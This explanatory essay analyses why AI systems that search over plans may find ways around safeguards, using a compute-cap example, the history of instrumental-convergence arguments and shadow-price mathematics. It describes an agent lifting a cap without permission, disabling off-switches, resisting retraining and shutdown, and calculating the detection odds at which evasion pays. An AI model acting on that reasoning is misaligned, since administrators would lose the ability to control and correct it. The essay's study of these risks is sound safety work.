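# Why thorough plan search finds ways around safeguards

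## The argument and what it assumes

Plan search is a way of deciding what to do in which a program generates candidate plans, predicts the results of each, scores those results and selects a plan with a high score. A plan is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing actions, that the system could carry out. Chess programs and route planners for delivery vans work this way. Many of the AI agents that companies now give long tasks with little supervision do too, though less neatly. The quantity the program uses to score plans is called the objective, and it may or may not match what people want from the system.

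People also restrict such systems with safeguards, such as a spending cap, an approval step, a monitor or an off-switch. AI safety researchers have long argued that a thorough plan search will find plans for circumvention, meaning plans that disable, evade or reshape a safeguard so that it no longer restricts the system, and that these plans will score well. This can happen without anyone building in hostility to the safeguard. A restriction that blocks harmful plans usually blocks some productive ones too, and a plan that removes the restriction makes the productive ones available again.

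### A job under a compute cap

Suppose an engineer gives a system ten days to complete 1,000 runs of a climate simulation. One processor completes one run a day. The cluster has 150 processors free, but a cap limits the system to 50, and only an administrator has the authority to raise it. The objective is to maximize the expected number of runs completed by the end of the tenth day. Here are five plans, with invented figures.

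| Plan | What happens | Expected runs |
|---|---|---|
| Work under the cap | 50 runs a day for ten days | 500 |
| Speed up the code first | Two days of rewriting, then 75 runs a day for eight days | 600 |
| Ask for the full 150 processors | Work continues; after a day the administrator agrees (40% chance) and the job finishes, or refuses and it reaches 500 | 700 |
| Ask, and speed up the code meanwhile | 40% chance that the job finishes; otherwise it reaches 600 | 760 |
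| Get the cap lifted without permission | Work continues for a day; then a 90% chance that the job finishes, and a 10% chance that the administrator notices and stops it at 50 | 905 |

The last score is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 50 = 905, which is 145 runs more than the best permitted plan's. An administrator's refusal enters this calculation the same way a slow processor does, by lowering the number of runs.

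The unauthorised plan easily loses its lead, though. If the job has only 400 runs, plain work under the cap finishes all of them, while lifting the cap scores 365 because the administrator might notice. The cap is then no longer a binding constraint, a restriction that changes which plan is best. If the job stays at 1,000 runs and the administrator has a chance *q* of noticing, the unauthorised plan scores 1,000 − 950*q*. That falls below the 760 for asking while speeding up the code once *q* passes about 25%. Asking while speeding up the code also comes first if the objective deducts 150 runs for any unauthorised change to the cap. A search that generated only the first four plans would never have considered the fifth.

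### The premises

Each of those changes removes one premise of the general argument, which runs as follows.

1. The system ranks plans by the outcomes it expects from them.
2. Some safeguard blocks plans that would score higher than any plan it permits.
3. The safeguard is part of the world that the system models, and the system's actions can affect it.
4. Getting past the safeguard costs less, in the objective's own terms, than it gains.
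5. The search is broad and deep enough to generate a plan that gets past it.
6. Nothing in the objective counts against such a plan.

A plan that gets around the safeguard therefore ranks near the top of the plans the system compares. It may not rank first, because predicted scores contain errors and the search may generate a clumsy version of the plan.

The argument so far concerns one system with one objective. The best-known version extends the conclusion to almost any long-term goal. It relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same few means serve a wide range of final goals. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares count avoiding shutdown and operating free of human interference among the targets "useful in the pursuit of almost any goal", though they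 allow an exception for a system that cares deeply about people. This version requires the premises to hold for nearly all objectives, and showing that they hold for one compute job does little to establish that.

### Existence, discovery and execution

People who discuss the argument often treat three claims as one: that plans for getting around safeguards exist, that a search finds them, and that a system carries them out.

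The existence claim is about the space of possible plans, so its truth doesn't depend on whether any system searches that space. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives a simple version of the claim. The example is a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ordered by how likely each is to work. Wentworth's character holds that most of the workable plans involve acquiring resources, usually in ways unfriendly to human values, and he points out that he has not yet mentioned an agent choosing or doing anything. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the same reasoning clearly fails if the goal is to win a chess game against a grandmaster. The claim must therefore depend on something about the particular task. One commenter answered that designers can describe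 the space of chess moves completely and confine the program to it, which excludes plans that act on the grandmaster or the power supply.

A search can miss a high-scoring plan. In a February 2025 essay on when AI systems would have reason to seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives two explanations of why a system might never think of a plan for "going rogue" (gaining power in ways nobody intended). The system may have no use for such a plan, just as most employees never think about embezzling and would reject the idea at once if they did. Or it would have chosen the plan but failed to think of it, like a person without scruples who never notices that they could profit from robbing an elderly neighbour. Carlsmith is more worried about relying on the second case, because safety then depends on a very capable system continuing to make mistakes.

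The six premises lead only to a ranking of plans. For anything to happen, the system must act on the ranking and keep acting on it, which Carlsmith lists as separate conditions. A language model may write a decent business plan without choosing its words for their effects on the world. A planner may also abandon its plan halfway. A system that only prints plans for an engineer to read may find the unauthorised plan without carrying anything out.

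In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) splits the usual thesis into two claims. Goal Realization says that certain means would help to achieve a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit says that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those means. Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the rule of law. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical online essay, also uses a bank robbery to show that an agent's other values can outweigh a real incentive. Thorstad adds that arguments about catastrophe require agents that would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A system that lifts its own compute cap falls far short of that.

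### Goals, horizon and search breadth

The two premises about goals are that the system ranks plans by outcomes and that nothing in its objective counts against circumvention. An agent that ranks actions only by their expected outcomes is called consequentialist. How much structure the ranking must have is debatable. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in the AI alignment wiki Arbital, requires the agent to be able to forecast the results of its actions and to prefer some results to others. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney describes the traditional thesis as resting on minimal instrumental rationality, which is supposed to let an observer predict some of an agent's intermediate goals without knowing anything about its final goals.

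*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a recent version of the argument about people's power to override a system, assumes considerably more. Its agent has preferences that are complete, transitive and continuous, and that satisfy the independence axiom, which means that mixing the same extra gamble into two options never reverses the choice between them. These conditions make it possible to rank plans by a single number, their expected utility. Clark's argument does not cover agents with gaps in their preferences, and Clark notes that Elliott Thornley's leading proposal for systems that accept shutdown introduces such gaps on purpose.

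A goal can also be temporary. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues that the standard takeover stories depend on a system whose preferences stay the same from one task to the next and extend beyond each training episode. A system might instead plan competently for whatever goal its latest instructions set, then drop it when the task ends. In the compute job, a goal that lasts ten days is enough for the unauthorised plan to rank first, so doubts about permanent goals are a stronger reason to doubt takeover than to doubt small circumventions.

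Whether anything in the objective counts against circumvention is harder to determine, because a system may have several goals at once. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set, which might include respect for human preferences. One would have to know all the goals and their weights. In the compute job, a deduction of 150 runs was enough, but there "unauthorised change to the cap" had a clear meaning. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a harder case. A system aims at human happiness and starts planning to give people heroin. Its programmers penalise that, and the system moves on to cocaine, then to research on a drug that is not yet on any list.

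The Arbital entry states three conditions for its argument. The search must select plans by their consequences (or by some other criterion that a similar plan would also meet), the domain must be too rich for anyone to describe every similar plan, and the designers must lack an exact specification of what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition because a person can check all nine squares, so a ban on the centre excludes everything that works like the centre. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that a design which maximises something and then subtracts penalties for bad solutions looks doomed anyway, and that reasonable people will mostly be working on other designs. His disagreement is about what developers will build rather than the argument's logic.

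Another possibility is to give the system an objective that gives it a reason to keep the safeguard. *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, by Yudkowsky, recommends that the designer of an off-switch first consider how to build an agent that does not mind someone pressing it. Clark's argument applies only to a system that treats its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in an override. A system that is unsure of its objective and learns something from a human veto can prefer to defer, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated and the people are reasonably rational. Philosophical analysis can identify which goals would satisfy the premise in this way and which would fail it. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained systems have such goals, since developers do not write a language model's goals by hand.

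The horizon is how far into the future results count towards the score. Instead of a sharp cut-off, many models use a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of a result with each further step. In the compute job, if only the first day counts, the unauthorised plan scores 50, the same as working under the cap. If two days count, it leads with 185, against 140 for asking. For the unauthorised plan to win, the horizon has to leave time both to get past the safeguard and to use the freedom gained. Carlsmith gives the example of a coding task due in ten minutes, where extra computing power might help in principle but the system may have no time to get it. He expects large-scale power-seeking to require a lot of patience, and doubts that most useful tasks do.

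Two premises therefore depend on the horizon: that the safeguard blocks better plans, and that the system gains more than it loses by getting past it. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a reason to expect that a ban on observed behaviour will block better plans. The behaviour was probably high in value, because the system was attempting it. There is no such reason to expect this of a generous cap set in advance. In constrained optimization, the shadow price can measure the gain as the improvement in the best achievable score per small unit of loosening. Theorems about sequential choice are relevant to how the comparison of gain and loss shifts as later results get more weight.

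Carlsmith compares the best rogue option with the best permitted one. In his example, an employee has an even chance of stealing about $10 million, but she would have to lie and then live abroad under another name, and she may like her job. Her choice depends as much on how good the permitted option is as on how tempting the money is. He thinks the older literature could skip most of this comparison because it assumed a system so powerful that its attempts would hardly ever fail, in which case even a slight gain is enough. Without that assumption, one has to compare the options in each case. When no available action against human override is worth taking, Clark speaks of a "regret" rather than an incentive.

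The premise about search covers both breadth, which is how many different candidate plans the system generates and scores, and depth, which is how many steps ahead those plans run. The unauthorised plan in the compute job takes at least two steps, first getting past the cap and then doing the extra work. The first step alone completes no additional runs, so a search limited to one step would find no benefit in it. Depth is different from horizon, which is the period over which the objective counts results. A system could have an objective that counts a whole year's results and a search that runs only two steps ahead.

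How far a search ranges also depends on what the system's model of the world contains. The argument assumes that the safeguard is part of that world and that the system's actions can affect it. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) set out an argument that restrictions fail by default against a sufficiently powerful agent because they are embedded in the same environment as the agent. The agent might act through other people or organisations, use tools or successors, disrupt the restricting mechanism itself, or do something nobody foresaw. They take no position on whether the wider hypothesis about extinction is true, but examine what a formal model must contain to test it. To represent the disruption of a restricting mechanism, the model must have every constraint operate from inside the environment. The rules of chess do not meet that condition because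 no legal move changes them, so a chess program cannot find a way around them however widely it searches.

A real compute cap is a setting on some machine and a decision by some administrator, and actions can in principle affect both. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* objects to relying on a search that runs and finds nothing, because the system may consider a class of strategies that its designers did not imagine. How likely that is depends partly on how the best score changes as the number of candidates grows, which statistics describes, and partly on how many steps a circumventing plan takes, which planning theory deals with. Experiments with automated searches test whether programs reach such plans in practice. For safeguards already in use, incident reports can show that a particular system had such a plan within reach.

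## How the claim developed

Worries about controlling intelligent machines are older than the argument from plan search. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all wrote about machines that might escape human control, mostly by outthinking people or acting too fast to be stopped. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that simply having a goal gives a machine a reason to resist control. Later authors defined his claim more precisely and applied it to more kinds of restriction.

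### Turing, Wiener and Good

Turing mentioned the off-switch in a lecture that the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951 (*A Transcript of Turing's Lecture*, 1951). He said that machines might one day think better than people do, and that even if people kept them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", the species would feel greatly humbled. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, rightly quotes the passage as an early warning about superintelligence, but Turing does not suggest there that a machine would do anything about the switch. In another 1951 text, included in Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and eventually to take control because of their ability, whatever their goals.

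Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was concerned with the machine's purpose. His main example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) was programs that play checkers. A learning program could review its past games and change the weight it gave to factors such as pieces gained. After 10 to 20 hours of this, these programs could beat the people who had written them, and their designers no longer understood many of the steps behind a move. Wiener thought this made it hard to step in. He wrote that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off," because people need to know what a machine is doing to stop it in time, and a fast machine may have done the damage before they find out.

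Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed to maximise productivity. It could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener concluded that when people cannot interfere efficiently with a machine, they had better make certain that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". The factory's objective differs from what its owner wants, but the factory does nothing to its off-switch. The owner could stop it on any day if he knew that he should, and a weekly stock report would probably have saved him.

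Wiener came closer to the later claim when he compared machines to slaves. People want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, he wrote, but complete subservience and complete intelligence "do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. He did not explain how a purpose such as making bottles would lead a machine to dominate its owners.

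Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing, remarked that a "selfish" machine might not want to design a much better one to replace it (Good, 1962). He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Good attributed the reluctance to selfishness, which a designer might hope to leave out.

In a much-quoted sentence from his 1965 paper on ultraintelligent machines, which surpass people at every intellectual activity, Good wrote that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make. Gizmodo points out that writers often drop his final condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In the next sentence, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, Good finds it curious that people so seldom make this point outside science fiction. He expected the machine itself to provide the instructions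 for controlling it, so people would need its cooperation before they could enforce it. Even so, he opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He went through the argument step by step in a ten-minute conference talk in Memphis in March 2008, using a chess-playing robot as his example. The revised transcript is his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

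Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Changing its own software is a valuable action because a better algorithm improves performance from then on. But a change that subtly altered the goal could do equally lasting harm, judged by the system's current goal. Omohundro expects a system that can foresee this to make its goals explicit as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and to protect that function from alteration. He also expects it to remove inconsistencies in its preferences. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and energy driving in circles.

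Resistance to shutdown follows in the same way. A robot that is turned off plays no more chess, so any plan that allows shutdown scores very low. The robot will therefore try to prevent it, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. It will also try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal, with no built-in concern for whom it hurts. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) later reduced the shutdown argument to one conditional sentence about chess. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends, while adults at his lectures had stood up red in the face to object.

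Omohundro already makes the wider claim about restrictions in the 2008 talk, where he says "There are a million ways to get around constraints." He imagines someone trying to stop a system from improving itself by denying it access to its own code. If the change serves the system's goals, he says, it will treat "any barriers as problems to solve". He then imagines giving the system an aversion to changing itself, and expects it to find an indirect way to get the same improvement.

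These two cases differ more than he acknowledges. A block on access lies outside the objective, so getting past it does not in itself lower a plan's score. An aversion is part of the objective. If it covers only direct changes to the code, indirect changes can still score well, which is the problem Arbital later called the nearest unblocked strategy. If it covers self-improvement by any route, a plan to get around it scores badly, so there is no reason for the search to select it. Omohundro's definition of a drive is consistent with this, since it excludes tendencies that designers have explicitly counteracted.

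Omohundro also needs more support for extending his argument from the off-switch to restrictions in general. Shutdown is an unusually easy case because the robot can't play any kind of chess once it is off, and being off would similarly block nearly any goal with work left to do. Other restrictions don't always get in the way. The compute cap in the earlier example doesn't limit the system if the job is small enough. Omohundro does argue that barriers to self-improvement would block something valuable, because the benefits of a better algorithm last. He gives no such reason for a spending cap or an approval step, and the argument would need one for each case.

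*AI prediction case study 5* assesses Omohundro's paper as a forecast. It divides his thesis into a weaker claim, that a generic AI design could end up with these drives, and a stronger one, that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence in the paper for the weaker claim. The chess robot supports that claim well, because one example is enough to show that something can happen. The assessment also notes that Omohundro treats all utility-maximising agents as one category and expects them all to behave similarly.

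### Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its usual name and standard definition. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, and if this holds for many different final goals and in many different situations. The instrumental convergence thesis is that several such values exist, which implies that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

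Bostrom's definition concerns how useful the means are, and the implication he draws from it concerns what agents will do. Thorstad later separated these two claims. Bostrom's wording also varies in strength. He introduces the thesis with goals that "almost any intelligent agent" would be likely to pursue, but his formal statement has only "many". An argument that a particular system will get around its safeguards needs the stronger wording, or evidence that the system is one of those many agents.

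Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If it is true, intelligence alone will not keep a system from having a dangerous goal, which raises the question of what systems with very different goals would have in common. He adds in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible, not about how easy it would be in practice to give a system whatever goal one likes.

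Bostrom was more careful than Omohundro about self-preservation. He argues that an agent whose goal "extends some way into the future" would, under a fairly wide range of conditions, care about surviving "to some degree". Software that can make exact copies of itself may have little need for any one copy to survive. Bostrom therefore treats keeping the same final goals as in a sense more fundamental than survival, which gives a system a reason to resist retraining as well as shutdown. He lists exceptions here too. For example, an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others could trust it in a bargain.

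Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological pull. Filing a tax return helps most people pursue most of their aims by averting trouble, but no one would normally say they have a drive to do it. Similarly, a system might have no feelings about a spending cap and get around it only because that makes for a better plan.

His book *Superintelligence* (2014) applied the thesis to safeguards. Bostrom distinguished capability control, which limits what a system can do, from motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Capability control includes confining the system, limiting its abilities, and setting tripwires that shut it down at signs of dangerous activity. He considered these measures temporary at best, because a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to defeat them and might succeed. He also argued that such a system has reason to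 cooperate while it is weak. If he is right, a safeguard's good record against weaker systems is poor evidence that it will work against stronger ones.

These arguments were not mathematical. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical. They and others later built formal models, though whether the resulting theorems apply to removing restrictions is a separate question.

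### Russell's coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought the argument to a wider public with a simpler example. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he describes a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. It has a strong incentive to disable its off-switch, he writes, because a machine "cannot achieve its original purpose if it is dead". The robot could finish this small task in minutes, so the incentive doesn't depend on long-term planning or a drive to improve itself.

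The strength of the incentive depends on numbers that Russell does not give. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will press the switch before the coffee arrives. Disabling it then raises the robot's chance of success by at most one percentage point. If tampering lowers that chance by more, for example by taking time or attracting attention, the robot does better to leave the switch alone. In Russell's example, fetching coffee is the robot's sole objective, so no other aim can outweigh even a tiny net gain from disabling the switch.

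Russell quotes Wiener's warning about the purpose put into the machine, but an ellipsis replaces Wiener's explanation that people could not interfere because the action would be over before they had the information to stop it. In Russell's article, people might fail to intervene because the machine has a reason to stop them. He applies this to confinement too, noting that nobody has yet invented a firewall that is secure even against ordinary humans. He also mocks the idea that we could just switch off superintelligent machines, as if they were too stupid to think of that possibility.

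Russell proposes changing the objective. The machine should aim to realise human values, start out uncertain about what they are, and learn about them by observing what people choose. A person who reaches for the off switch then gives the machine evidence that it is about to do something wrong, so it benefits from leaving the switch working. This benefit depends on the machine having something left to learn, so Russell wants it never to become completely certain.

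### The 2025 restatement and Amodei's objection

Yudkowsky and Soares state the claim very broadly in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* (2025). They compare convergent means to petrol, which almost all drivers need wherever they are going. As in the book, they say that the danger comes from indifference rather than malice. They argue that a superintelligence would prefer plans that are more likely to succeed, and therefore plans in which other agents make few or no relevant decisions. While it still depended on people, it would also avoid doing anything that might lead them to shut it down.

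On this account, the obstacle is people's ability to interfere at all, including in ways no one has yet thought of. In the compute job, asking scored lower because the request might be refused, and any other point where a person decides something could lower a plan's score in the same way. However, the supplement is about a superintelligence that could expect to succeed, and a weaker system may do better by asking.

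Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks that arguments of this kind prove much less than their proponents believe. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he criticises a version about training. In this version, a developer trains a model on many different tasks in which gaining power helps, and the model picks up either a general tendency to seek power or a way of reasoning about each task that leads it to do so. Amodei calls this a vague argument about incentives with hidden assumptions. He stresses the assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a clean, consequentialist manner. He writes that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex. Models absorb a range of humanlike personas from human writing, and he believes that later training mostly selects among these. Training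 can also teach a model how to do a task, so it doesn't have to work out a method from the goal alone.

He does accept a more moderate version of the claim, which is that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons and some of those behaviours will be persistent and destructive. A power-hungry persona picked up from fiction could be one of them. He rejects the idea that first principles show such an outcome to be inevitable, or even probable.

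Amodei's objection concerns both how many goals a system has and how it chooses its actions. The number of goals matters less than his wording suggests. Omohundro's talk allowed for a robot that plays both chess and checkers, and the 2025 supplement describes a system that cares about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things". A reader commenting on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Amodei, quotes Yudkowsky's earlier argument that a superintelligence wanting paperclips and staples would give the same results as one wanting only paperclips. In the compute job, adding an aim such as saving electricity would do little to protect the cap, but adding just one aim that gave weight to the administrator's authority could protect it.

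Amodei's point about how systems choose is harder to answer. Mowshowitz replies that power is useful for any goal it does not directly contradict, and that a system guided by virtues or rules would also conclude that it should become more powerful. But he allows that a rule-following system might pursue power "under its restrictions". Such a system could gather money and processors while keeping to every cap people had set, so the reply supports Omohundro's conclusion about resources but not the one about barriers. Mowshowitz also expects the complexity that Amodei describes to fade as systems become more capable, as he thinks it does in people who become very advanced in one field. But single-minded people can still follow rules, as a chess grandmaster can while caring only about winning.

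## What a binding safeguard is worth to an optimizer

A system gains from getting past a safeguard only if the safeguard was limiting how well it could meet its objective. Constrained optimization, the mathematics of finding the best option within set limits, can be used to calculate the size of that effect. Economists have used the same mathematics to estimate what regulation costs carmakers and banks.

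### A cap and its shadow price

Suppose a system that uses *c* units of compute produces a net output of 100·ln(1 + *c*) − 2*c*. The first term is the value of the work done, which rises more slowly as *c* grows because the system does the most useful work first. The 2*c* is the cost of running the machines. A cap limits *c* to 9.

Osborne, in *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, sets out the standard form of such problems: make *f*(*x*) as large as possible while keeping *g*(*x*) at or below a limit *b*. At the solution the constraint either binds, so that changing the limit changes the solution, or is slack, so that a small change in the limit has no effect. The usual method combines the objective and the constraint in one expression, the Lagrangian:

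*L* = *f*(*x*) − λ(*g*(*x*) − *b*)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is a penalty for each unit used above the limit and an equal reward for each unit left unused. The right λ is the one at which a solver free to use any amount would stop exactly at the limit. For the compute cap, *L* = 100·ln(1 + *c*) − 2*c* − λ(*c* − 9). This is greatest where its slope is zero, so 100/(1 + *c*) − 2 − λ = 0. Setting *c* = 9 gives λ = 8. At that point, a little more compute would add output at a rate of 10 per unit and running costs at a rate of 2 per unit.

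*Optimization with an equality constraint*, another page of Osborne's tutorial, shows that the multiplier is also the rate at which the best achievable score rises as the limit loosens. Economists call this rate the shadow price. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* give the example of a firm with fixed stocks of raw materials, where the shadow price of a material is what the firm would pay for one more unit of it.

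If the cap were 60, the system would still stop at 49 units, because each further unit costs more to run than it produces. The cap would be slack, so its shadow price would be zero. The general rule, called complementary slackness, is that the solution lies at the limit, the shadow price is zero, or both, as with a cap of exactly 49.

The Lagrange multiplier on a cap is never negative, because loosening the cap leaves every old option open and adds new ones, so the best achievable score cannot fall. A system that ranks plans only by its objective therefore never does worse when a cap is removed, as long as nothing else changes. In practice, something else often would change. For example, an administrator may be lending the machines only because the cap is there, in which case the system does better with the cap in place.

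The shadow price applies only to a small change in the cap. Without the cap, the system would use 49 units and its net output would rise from about 212 to about 293, a gain of 81. Multiplying the price of 8 by the 40 extra units gives 320, almost four times the actual gain. The estimate is too high because the gain from each extra unit shrinks, from about 7.5 for the tenth unit to less than 0.5 for the fortieth.

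Boyd and Vandenberghe give the general result in *Convex Optimization*. In most convex problems, including those with steadily diminishing returns like this one, the shadow price multiplied by the amount of loosening is an upper limit on the gain. A low price therefore guarantees that loosening the constraint will gain little, but a high price doesn't guarantee a large gain. When the constraint is tightened, the price multiplied by the amount of tightening is a lower limit on the loss. For example, the system loses 59 when the cap is cut from 9 to 4, while the price multiplied by the size of the cut is 40.

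These limits can fail when returns come in lumps. Suppose a program needs at least 40 units to start. Under a cap of 9, a tenth unit is useless and the shadow price is zero, yet removing the cap makes the job possible. The cap is binding in the sense that matters here, since it changes which plan is best. Many safeguards are similarly all or nothing. An approval step is either in place or not, so the only useful comparison is between the best score with it and the best score without it.

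### Whether lifting the cap pays

The system can gain the full 81 only if lifting the cap uses no output and is certain to work. Suppose an attempt uses 10 units of output whether or not it succeeds, and the system produces nothing if it is caught. With a chance *q* of being caught, the attempt has an expected score of 293 × (1 − *q*) − 10. Staying under the cap scores 212, so the attempt has a higher expected score only if *q* is below about 24%.

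That threshold is (81 − 10)/293, where 81 is the output gained by removing the cap, 10 is the output used up by the attempt, and 293 is the output the system forfeits if someone catches it. The threshold depends heavily on where the cap is.

| Cap | Shadow price | Gain from removing the cap | An attempt pays if the chance of being caught is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 140 | 44% |
| 9 | 8 | 81 | 24% |
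| 19 | 3 | 32 | 7% |
| 39 | 0.5 | 2 | Never pays |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | Never pays |

A cap of 39 still binds, but the system would gain less from removing it than it would lose in the attempt. A binding constraint is therefore not always worth circumventing, even for a system with no other reason to leave it alone.

The amount an attempt uses up also matters. If an attempt on the cap of 9 takes 40 units instead of 10, the threshold falls to 14%, and above 81 units no attempt is worthwhile. A longer horizon makes a one-off loss like this matter less. The consequences of a failed attempt can matter more. If the administrator just restores the cap and lets the system carry on, a 10-unit attempt is worthwhile at any chance of being caught below 88%. If the system instead loses a further 500 units on top of its output, the threshold is 9%.

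Raising the cap from 9 to 19 thus discourages an attempt slightly more than a fine of 500 does. It also has little downside if 19 units are safe, though the administrator may have had good reasons for choosing 9. Both measures still depend on *q*, the system's own estimate of its chances. With the cap at 9 and no fine, a monitor that would catch half of all attempts does not deter a system that puts the chance of being caught at a tenth. A cap of 39 avoids this problem, because an attempt would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to go unnoticed.

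### A price is not a motive

These calculations added an option that the original problem did not contain. In that problem, the solver chooses only a value of *c* between 0 and 9. It may calculate the shadow price of 8 along the way, but it has no action that would change the cap, so it treats the cap as fixed however high the shadow price is.

*Optimization with an equality constraint* illustrates the gap with an example meant only to explain the multiplier. A law requires a firm to use equal amounts of two inputs, but the firm would make more profit with slightly more of one. A government inspector offers to overlook a small excess for a bribe. The most the firm would pay is roughly the excess multiplied by the shadow price, λ, which comes to a third of the excess with the example's figures. The shadow price was the same before the offer, but bribery was not an option in the firm's problem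 then, and the solution was to obey the law.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalises this distinction using diagrams in which arrows show what affects what. A variable has value of control if the agent could score higher by deciding how that variable behaves. It has an instrumental control incentive if the agent's decision can affect the score through that variable. The paper proves that a variable in a diagram can have value of control only if a chain of arrows leads from it to the score once any information that an optimal agent could ignore is removed. It can have an instrumental control incentive only if a chain leads from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the score.

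Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends posts to a user and tries to maximise clicks. The user's original opinions affect the clicks, so they have value of control, but no post can change what the user thought before seeing it. Posts can change the user's later opinions, which also affect the clicks, so the program may gain by manipulating them. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the program for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would then not increase the program's reward.

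In the diagram, an arrow leads from the compute cap to net output, but none leads to the cap from the system's choice of how much compute to use. The cap therefore has value of control but no instrumental control incentive. Giving the system a command that changes the cap, or an administrator it can write to, adds the missing arrow. A polite request and an intrusion look the same in the diagram, because both affect output through the cap.

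An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), called positive value of control an "intervention incentive", a name easily mistaken for a prediction about what an agent will do. The 2021 definitions suit safeguards better because they account for what the agent can affect. But they don't measure how strong an incentive is, so one still needs figures like those in the table to tell which caps are worth attacking.

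### Three places for a safeguard

A planning problem can include a limit of 9 units as a restriction built into the solver, a penalty in the objective, or a device in the world that the system models. The shadow price may be 8 in all three cases, but the search treats the limit differently in each.

If the designer builds the limit into the solver, the solver generates only plans that use 9 units or fewer. A wider search doesn't change this, just as it doesn't lead a chess program to make illegal moves. The weak point is the definition of *c*. If the designer counted only the machines in one building, a plan could keep *c* at 9, satisfying the formal constraint, but defeat its purpose by renting computing power elsewhere.

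A penalty leaves every amount of compute available but lowers the score of some amounts. In this example, a penalty of 8 per unit leads the system to choose 9 units, as a cap would. But the right penalty depends on the value of the work. If that value doubles to 200·ln(1 + *c*), the same penalty leads the system to use 19 units, while a built-in limit still holds it to 9.

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) criticise the use of fixed penalties for requirements that are supposed to be non-negotiable when training large neural networks. They accept that in convex problems a penalty equal to the multiplier recovers the constrained solution, but training a neural network is rarely a convex problem, and developers rarely know the multiplier in advance. In one of their examples, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and it took seven training runs to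 find an acceptable penalty.

For some problems no fixed penalty works. One example is minimising cos *x*, for *x* between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin *x* at or below some limit less than 1. With any penalty coefficient below 1, the solver goes to the end of the range where sin *x* is 1, which breaks the limit. With any coefficient above 1, it goes to the other end, where sin *x* is 0, and uses none of its allowance. No fixed coefficient leads the solver to the right answer, which is in between, where sin *x* equals the limit.

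Their third objection is the most relevant to safeguards. A penalty turns a requirement into something the system can trade against performance. A language model that is supposed to give no unsafe responses may give a few to be slightly more helpful, without anyone having openly stated that trade. Raising a stated limit visibly relaxes the requirement, but lowering a penalty can do the same while looking like routine tuning.

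Ramirez and colleagues recommend methods that target the limit directly. The simplest starts with the multiplier at zero, raises it while the model is breaking the constraint and lowers it when the model is inside the limit. With the compute cap, the system would start at 49 units of compute and ideally settle at 9, with a multiplier of 8. They acknowledge that a constraint satisfied on the training data may not hold on new data. A hard constraint in training also restricts the training procedure rather than the trained system's later plans, so a model trained this way could still encounter a compute cap as a setting on a machine.

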